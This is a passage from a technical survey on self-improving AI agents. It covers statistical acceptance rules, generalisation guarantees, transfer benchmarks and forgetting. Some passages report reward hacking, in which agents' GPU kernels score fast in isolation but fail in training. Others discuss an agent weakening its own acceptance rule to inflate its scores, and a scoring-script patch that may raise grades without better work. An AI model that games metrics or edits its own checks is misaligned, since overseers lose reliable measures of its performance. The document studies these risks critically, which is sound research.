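Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the probability that a run ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. With a total error budget of 5%, one of its schedules gives 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and 0.42% to the third. The search freezes its candidate, then tests it on evidence that is still valid after that choice, such as newly sampled tasks. This avoids counting histories, but it needs a supply of new tasks.

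The supply of tasks may have to be large. With the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 59,000 tasks are enough to give a real improvement of two percentage points a 90% chance of passing the first test. By the tenth test, the figure is about 92,000. New random draws from a fixed pool are also allowed, but then the guarantee covers only performance on that pool, so a search could overfit the pool and still have a valid certificate.

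*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the probability of error for each candidate separately. It treats the test as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and ignoring tasks on which the candidate and the present solver get the same result. The stake grows by half each time the candidate wins and shrinks by half each time it loses. PACE accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the present solver, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, so PACE can check after every task and stop early.

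Eight straight wins are enough for PACE to accept a candidate. A record of 30 wins and 10 losses gives $1.5^{30} \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 187, so PACE also accepts the candidate that REUSE rejected in the first round.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own prompts, using only 40 questions to judge each revision. In one test, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied from one attempt to the next. A search that kept every revision with a higher score accepted 13–21 per run. A check on 120 separate questions identified 72–100% of these as false promotions, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no revisions and kept performance at its starting level. When one large improvement was available, PACE found it. These results come from five runs per setting.

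A 5% limit on false promotions per candidate can still allow about ten of them in 200 rounds of useless proposals. PACE's guarantee also doesn't account for a proposer that adapts to the reused questions. ZayxShawn treats this gap as something to check by experiment. *SAGE* (2026), which uses a similar paired test, acknowledges the same gap.

Gao, Qi and Cui (*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, 2026) designed a method, TRUST, that limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad. TRUST never regains the error budget it uses, but each accepted change lets it apply a less strict test while using the same amount of that budget, so it can more easily keep accepting improvements late in a run. They compared it with other rules on question answering and programming, using two language models, 200 validation examples and 30 rounds. The averages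 below cover all six combinations of model and task.

| Acceptance rule | Average gain | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes between them. With 200 examples and a 5% error budget, the simplest test requires a measured gain of about 19 points to accept the first change, so these results reflect the small sample more than the method.

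TRUST did much better in the experiment than it guarantees. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, it guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by ten points or more. The guarantee also assumes that, on reused examples, a change bad enough to reject looks at most two points better than the ten-point limit allows. Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right size of this two-point allowance from data. In one of the six combinations, 23% of accepted changes brought no improvement when they made no allowance for reuse, but all of them did when they tripled the two-point allowance.

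Accepting every higher score produced far more false promotions than TRUST, but the average final gain was only 1.2 points lower. The choice of rule matters more when people use the solver during the search. When every higher score was accepted, the score fell at some point in the run by an average of 5.0 points from an earlier high, compared with 0.05 points under TRUST.

### Losses behind a rising average

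A change that produces a real improvement in the average score can still remove an old skill. A prompt that makes a model better at arithmetic might also make it ignore the required answer format. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) cites measurements in which changes that raised the average also caused failures on 2.5–43% of the items the previous version had solved.

A search can limit losses in each category by rejecting any candidate that scores more than, say, two points below the original solver in that category. Hamm and Zhang prove that no category can then fall below its starting level by more than this tolerance plus the measurement error, however many changes the search accepts. If the search compared each candidate only with the current solver, ten changes could each take two points from the same category, lowering its score by 20 points. Comparing each candidate with the category's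 best score so far also protects later gains.

They tested this on a language model that edited its own prompt for several kinds of reasoning task. Without a check on each category, the model lost a category at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even though the average rose. The final prompt never showed the loss, so testing only that prompt would have missed it. With either fixed comparison, none of the 30 runs lost a category. These checks work like PowerPlay's retention check, but they apply to average scores instead of single tasks. They also make the search reject more changes.

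### Why the reachable family has to stay bounded

The methods so far limit how much information a search gets from its evaluation set. Another approach is to limit which solvers the search can reach. Wang and colleagues, whose learner kept adding powers to a polynomial, proved that learning guarantees survive self-modification only if the set of all reachable solvers has a bounded VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexibly a set of solvers can label points.

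The limit has to apply to all the versions the agent can reach, taken together, because limiting each version separately gives no protection against overfitting. Suppose an agent replaces one lookup table with another, round after round. Each table is a single solver that gives a single set of labels, so its VC dimension is zero. But if the agent can eventually reach every possible table, it can find one that matches any set of labels, including random ones.

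If the whole family of solvers has a finite VC dimension, a large enough sample gives a nearly correct score for every solver in it at once, so it doesn't matter how the agent chose among them. If the VC dimension is infinite, for any sample size there is a data source on which the agent can fit its sample perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

A change to the training algorithm is harmless in this respect if the set of solvers the agent can reach stays the same. Adding layers, a larger memory or new tools can enlarge that set. Wang and colleagues' agent makes a change only when it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility. But if the utility function rewards a better fit to limited data, or greater flexibility, the agent can prove this for every change and still lose its ability to learn reliably.

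If the cap on the family is fixed, the agent can reuse its validation data for any number of changes, as long as nobody used that data to choose the cap or the acceptance threshold. The number of accepted changes is limited in any case. If the true error starts at 30%, can't go below 10%, and must fall by at least one point with each accepted change, there can be at most 20 accepted changes.

The cap is hard to use with modern networks. The acceptance rule requires a measured improvement of at least twice the possible measurement error, which grows with the VC dimension. For a dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 validation examples, the required improvement is around 63 percentage points, ignoring the constant in the formula. Few real changes could achieve that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often generalise far better than such worst-case theory predicts. Their theorem shows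 that an agent without a cap has no guarantee that holds for every source of data, but such an agent may still do well on the data it meets. The theorem also assumes a fixed source of independent examples, which a search that invents its own tasks doesn't have.

All these guarantees depend on the acceptance rule staying in force. An agent that can edit the rule may find that a weaker one lets it make more changes and raises its measured score. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the rule out of the agent's reach, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the cap. They don't claim that this is a full solution, because that requirement then needs protecting too. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that the candidates can't change. The Gödel machine can rewrite even its own proof searcher, but it must first prove that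 the rewrite is useful, and the proof has to account for every later change the new searcher would make.

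## Whether self-improving agents do better on tasks they were not selected on

Statistical acceptance rules cover only tasks like those in the evaluation set. In 2026 several groups took agents that rewrite their own code or instructions and tested them on tasks that the search had not used to decide which changes to keep.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model, such as a language model, and a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Systems like Absolute Zero, which train a solver on tasks they make themselves, change the model's weights. An agent that rewrites its own code changes only the scaffold, which is faster and easier to undo than changing the weights.

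### AIDE² and its hidden grades

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. It rewrites a research agent, a program that edits code to raise a measurable score, such as the accuracy of a trained model. One round has three steps:

1. **Propose.** An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far.
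2. **Run.** The new research agent works on tasks in machine learning, contest-style optimisation and agent design. It receives a public score for each version of its solution, and hands in one version when it has spent a fixed budget.
3. **Grade.** A scoring program tests that version on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score, and AIDE² keeps the rewrite if this beats the best grade so far.

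Without private data, a research agent could win by fitting its solutions closely to the public scores. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores, so a search that used only those scores might have kept them. The fixed budget also prevents a rewrite from winning just by spending more.

However, the private scores are hidden only from the research agent. The outer agent reads the resulting grades every round, so adaptive overfitting is still possible. AIDE² also accepts any higher grade without a statistical test.

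In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's research agent, which its staff had developed over two years. The accepted rewrites added an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so one or more of the seven may not be real improvements. The final grade is also probably somewhat inflated by luck, because it is the highest of up to 100 noisy measurements. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

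Part of the rise may not reflect better research ability. One task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this, which could raise the grade without improving the agent's solutions. The final agent also has a rule for avoiding solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

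### Results on four outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the search. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research codebases. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, had a single task, which was to improve the core of a physics-based weather forecasting model. The table gives average scores with one standard error, a measure of how much an average varies by chance.

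| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Accepted at step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final, accepted at step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

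The final agent beat the original on all four, which is good evidence that the search did more than fit its own tasks. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is clear on ALE-Bench, small on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. AIDE² accepted two more rewrites after step 47, and together they clearly improved only the ALE-Bench score.

The weather result is the most interesting because the selection tasks included nothing like weather forecasting. Both rewritten agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three of their attempts, while the original and human-engineered agents each found a comparable solution in at most one of three. This is a large gain in reliability, but a single task is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general.

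One of the accepted changes would help with almost any long task. The original agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, whereas the final agent uses a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the original's, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can try more solutions on the same budget. They also stay within the model's length limit, which the original agent's prompts exceeded in five of its 54 FML-Bench runs, ending those runs early. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components account for the gains.

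They also tested for reward hacking, raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and received each kernel's speed in isolation as their score. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup.

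The rate was 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent, 39% (15) for the step-47 agent and 32% (12) for the final one. The overall fall is moderate evidence of a real change, but the human-engineered agent's rate of 39% is only three cases higher than the final agent's. The measure also counts legitimate kernels whose speedups don't carry over. One possible cause of the fall is an instruction in the final agent's prompts that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions, but nobody tested this instruction separately.

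Weco's human-engineered agent was the outer agent throughout the main run, so the run doesn't show that the rewritten agents were any better at rewriting. The researchers tested this in six further runs, three with the step-47 agent in the outer role and three with the human-engineered agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

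### Rewriting without task scores

Some of these gains may come from sensible rewriting and not from selection. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed task scores from the search. Its agents revised their own code ten times, using records of earlier revisions, such as which tools had failed and what the agent had changed. Each search produced two agents, whose average success rate was about 1 to 7 percentage points higher than the original agent's in all six combinations of three programming benchmarks and two model families.

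Yang and colleagues compared SelfSearch with two searches that scored every version on ten programming tasks. On 110 other tasks from the same benchmark, with DeepSeek models, both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3%, while the agents from the score-based searches solved 81.8% and 86.4%. With GPT models, all the methods were within three percentage points of each other. Changes can therefore help on other tasks even if the search didn't use task scores to select them. But the experiment is a weak test of whether selecting by score helps, because a score on ten tasks has a Hoeffding margin of about 43 percentage points. In AIDE², some plausible rewrites lowered the grade by as much as 0.09, so grading did filter out harmful changes.

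### Five levels of transfer

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measured how far improvements carry over by using games, because a program can generate new instances of a game at a chosen difficulty. They defined five levels:

- **G0:** a task that the agent has already attempted
- **G1:** new instances of the same game at the same difficulty
- **G2:** harder instances of the same game
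- **G3:** a different game that mainly needs the same ability
- **G4:** a game that mainly needs a different ability

The researchers tested three methods of self-improvement on six games, two each for planning, reasoning and exploration. ACE adds advice to a playbook, AHE revises the agent's prompt, tools and control code, and HyperAgents uses an improver that can edit the agent's whole code repository. After each new training task, the method revised the agent using feedback from its attempt. If the method produced several versions, they all ran on that same task, so the choice between them depended on a single instance.

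Xu and colleagues report each gain as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

On Sweepmine, a game like Minesweeper, AHE raised the score on new instances from 0.150 to 0.436. With a reference score of 1, this closed about 34% of the gap. The percentages can mislead when the gap is small. On a farming game, AHE's score fell only from 1.105 to 1.080, but this counts as −33.8%. It is therefore safer to count how many combinations of method and game improved:

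| Level | Comparisons | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0, earlier tasks | 18 | 10 |
| G1, new instances | 18 | 16 |
| G2, harder instances | 18 | 14 |
| G3, another game, same ability | 18 | 9 |
| G4, another ability (HyperAgents only) | 8 | 5 |

If each comparison were an independent coin toss, at least 16 of the 18 would show an improvement less than 0.1% of the time. The gains on new instances are therefore real overall, and most extended to harder instances. Results on a different game were close to even, with seven declines and two ties, and depended on which game was used for practice. Practice on Hero, a game about working out hidden rules, improved all three methods' scores on Sweepmine, but practice on Sweepmine slightly lowered their scores on Hero. In the best case, HyperAgents scored 1.191 on the farming game after practising only on a card-battle game, compared with 1.179 after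 practising on the farming game itself.

The ranking of methods also changed with difficulty. On the farming game, HyperAgents scored higher than AHE on new instances (1.179 to 1.080) but lower on harder ones (0.942 to 1.069). The ranking reversed because of the starting agents: on the harder instances, HyperAgents improved from 0.857, while AHE started at 1.073 and got slightly worse. A higher final score can therefore come from a better starting agent rather than better self-improvement.

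Scores on earlier tasks fell in eight of the 18 comparisons. Half of these falls were smaller than 0.02, so they may be noise. The largest fall was on Minecraft, where AHE went from 0.903 to 0.728. If the agents had mainly stored answers, earlier tasks should have shown the most consistent gains, but scores improved less often on them than on new instances. The two levels aren't fully comparable, though, because G0 (earlier tasks) covers only the revisions between a task's first attempt and its repeat, while G1 (new instances) compares the agents from before and after the whole run.

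### Replacing mastered problems with harder ones

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, let the selection tasks change as the agent improved. Their agent writes mathematical proofs in Lean and can rewrite its own prompts, tools and working method, but not the program that checks the proofs. The original agent made one attempt at each proof.

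The search started with 76 problems at three levels, from warm-up exercises to problems from the Putnam university competition. After each generation, if the best agent had solved more than 30% of the set, the search could replace up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved. If the best agent was solving at least 70% of the problems at a retired problem's level, the replacement came from the next level up. Otherwise, it came from the same level.

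The search treats each replacement problem as unsolved until an agent attempts it, an assumption that a novelty check is meant to test. It then runs the best agent on the updated set, but only to measure how much harder the set has become. Suppose the agent had solved 42 of the 76 problems, and the search replaced six of the solved ones. If the agent can already solve two of the new problems, those two stay in the set, the agent's score falls to 38, and the search multiplies its measure of difficulty by 42/38, or about 1.11.

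Li and colleagues ran this search for 15 generations, changing the set of training problems along the way, and tested agents on 244 held-out problems from miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems. The original agent solved 12.7% of the held-out problems, and the best agent from this search solved 45.1%. In a second search, which kept the original 76 training problems throughout, the two agents with the highest training scores solved 32.0% and 26.6%.

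The improvement over the original agent is large, but it comes partly from making more attempts. The successful agents write a whole proof, run Lean, read the error messages and try again. They also check that the theorems they cite exist. The search did not penalise agents for using more time or tokens, whereas AIDE² gave every agent the same budget. Li and colleagues note that one hand-designed system, using a different language model, solves 99.2% of the same test.

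The comparison between the two searches doesn't isolate the value of dropping solved problems, for several reasons:

- **Luck:** Each search ran only once. An agent from generation 2 of the changing search already solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, when at most 12 of the 76 problems could have changed. About half of the final 13-point gap was therefore there before the two searches had become very different.
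- **Unequal testing:** Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the changing search but only two from the fixed one, and one of the nine solved just 11.9%. The best of nine varied agents will tend to beat the best of two. In this case the best agent was also the top scorer of the last generation, so a simple rule of taking the final winner would have picked it too.
- **Several changes at once:** The fixed search neither retired problems nor added any. The advantage could come from removing solved problems, from adding harder ones, or just from seeing new ones.

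A better experiment would run each search several times and add versions that replace problems at random or only with others of the same level. Xu and colleagues provide a partial comparison from their card-battle game. HyperAgents scored 0.772 on new instances after practising on a single repeated instance, 1.433 after practising on varied instances of the same difficulty, and 1.332 when the difficulty increased steadily. Variety helped a great deal in that game, but increasing the difficulty added nothing. On new instances of Hero, however, increasing the difficulty gave the best of the four scores.

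The search's own scores did not predict held-out performance well. To compare agents across generations, the search multiplies each agent's score by a measure of problem difficulty. The agents from generations 2 and 9 had adjusted scores of about 0.69 and 0.68, but they solved 38.9% and 11.9% of the held-out problems. The difficulty measure depends on rerunning one top-scoring agent on new problems. That agent's first score probably included some luck, so its second would tend to be lower even if the new problems were no harder.

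### Breadth and forgetting

AIDE² improved on all four outside benchmarks, whereas the agents in Xu and colleagues' study improved on a different game in only half of the comparisons. A likely reason is that AIDE² graded every rewrite on several kinds of task together, so a trick that helped with only one kind had little effect on the grade. In the game experiments, each agent practised on one game at a time, and most of the changes it kept were specific to that game (92% for AHE). Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same method on one kind of task and then on a mixture.

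None of the three studies has a retention check like PowerPlay's. AIDE² compares only average grades, and the Lean search never retests a problem after retiring it. Only Xu and colleagues measured what happened to earlier tasks.

Losses are much larger when an agent moves from one kind of work to another. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, first used a method called Meta-Harness to improve a coding agent on 50 bug-fixing tasks, raising its success rate from 82% to 94%. They then used Meta-Harness to improve the agent for five rounds on adding features to software, and its success rate on the original bug-fixing tasks fell to 32%. When the second kind of work was writing tests, the agent lost almost all its ability to fix bugs. With AHE, another method they tried, it lost all of that ability.

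The language model's weights never changed, so the agents hadn't lost the underlying knowledge. Zhao and colleagues traced 87.1% of the newly failed tasks to checks and rules designed for the newer work. For example, a submission check that accepts only test files helps when the task is to write tests, but it blocks every bug fix.

Performance on new tasks is a poor guide to whether an agent has lost old skills. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that some methods kept old skills better but did worse on newly introduced tasks. Averages can also hide lost skills. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which tested agents on trading data, a minority of runs accounted for most of the losses.

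The losses come from the scaffold, so a developer can undo them by restoring an earlier version, or keep one version for each kind of work and switch between them. This protects old skills, but an unfamiliar task may not clearly fit any version, and someone would still have to test which one handles it best.
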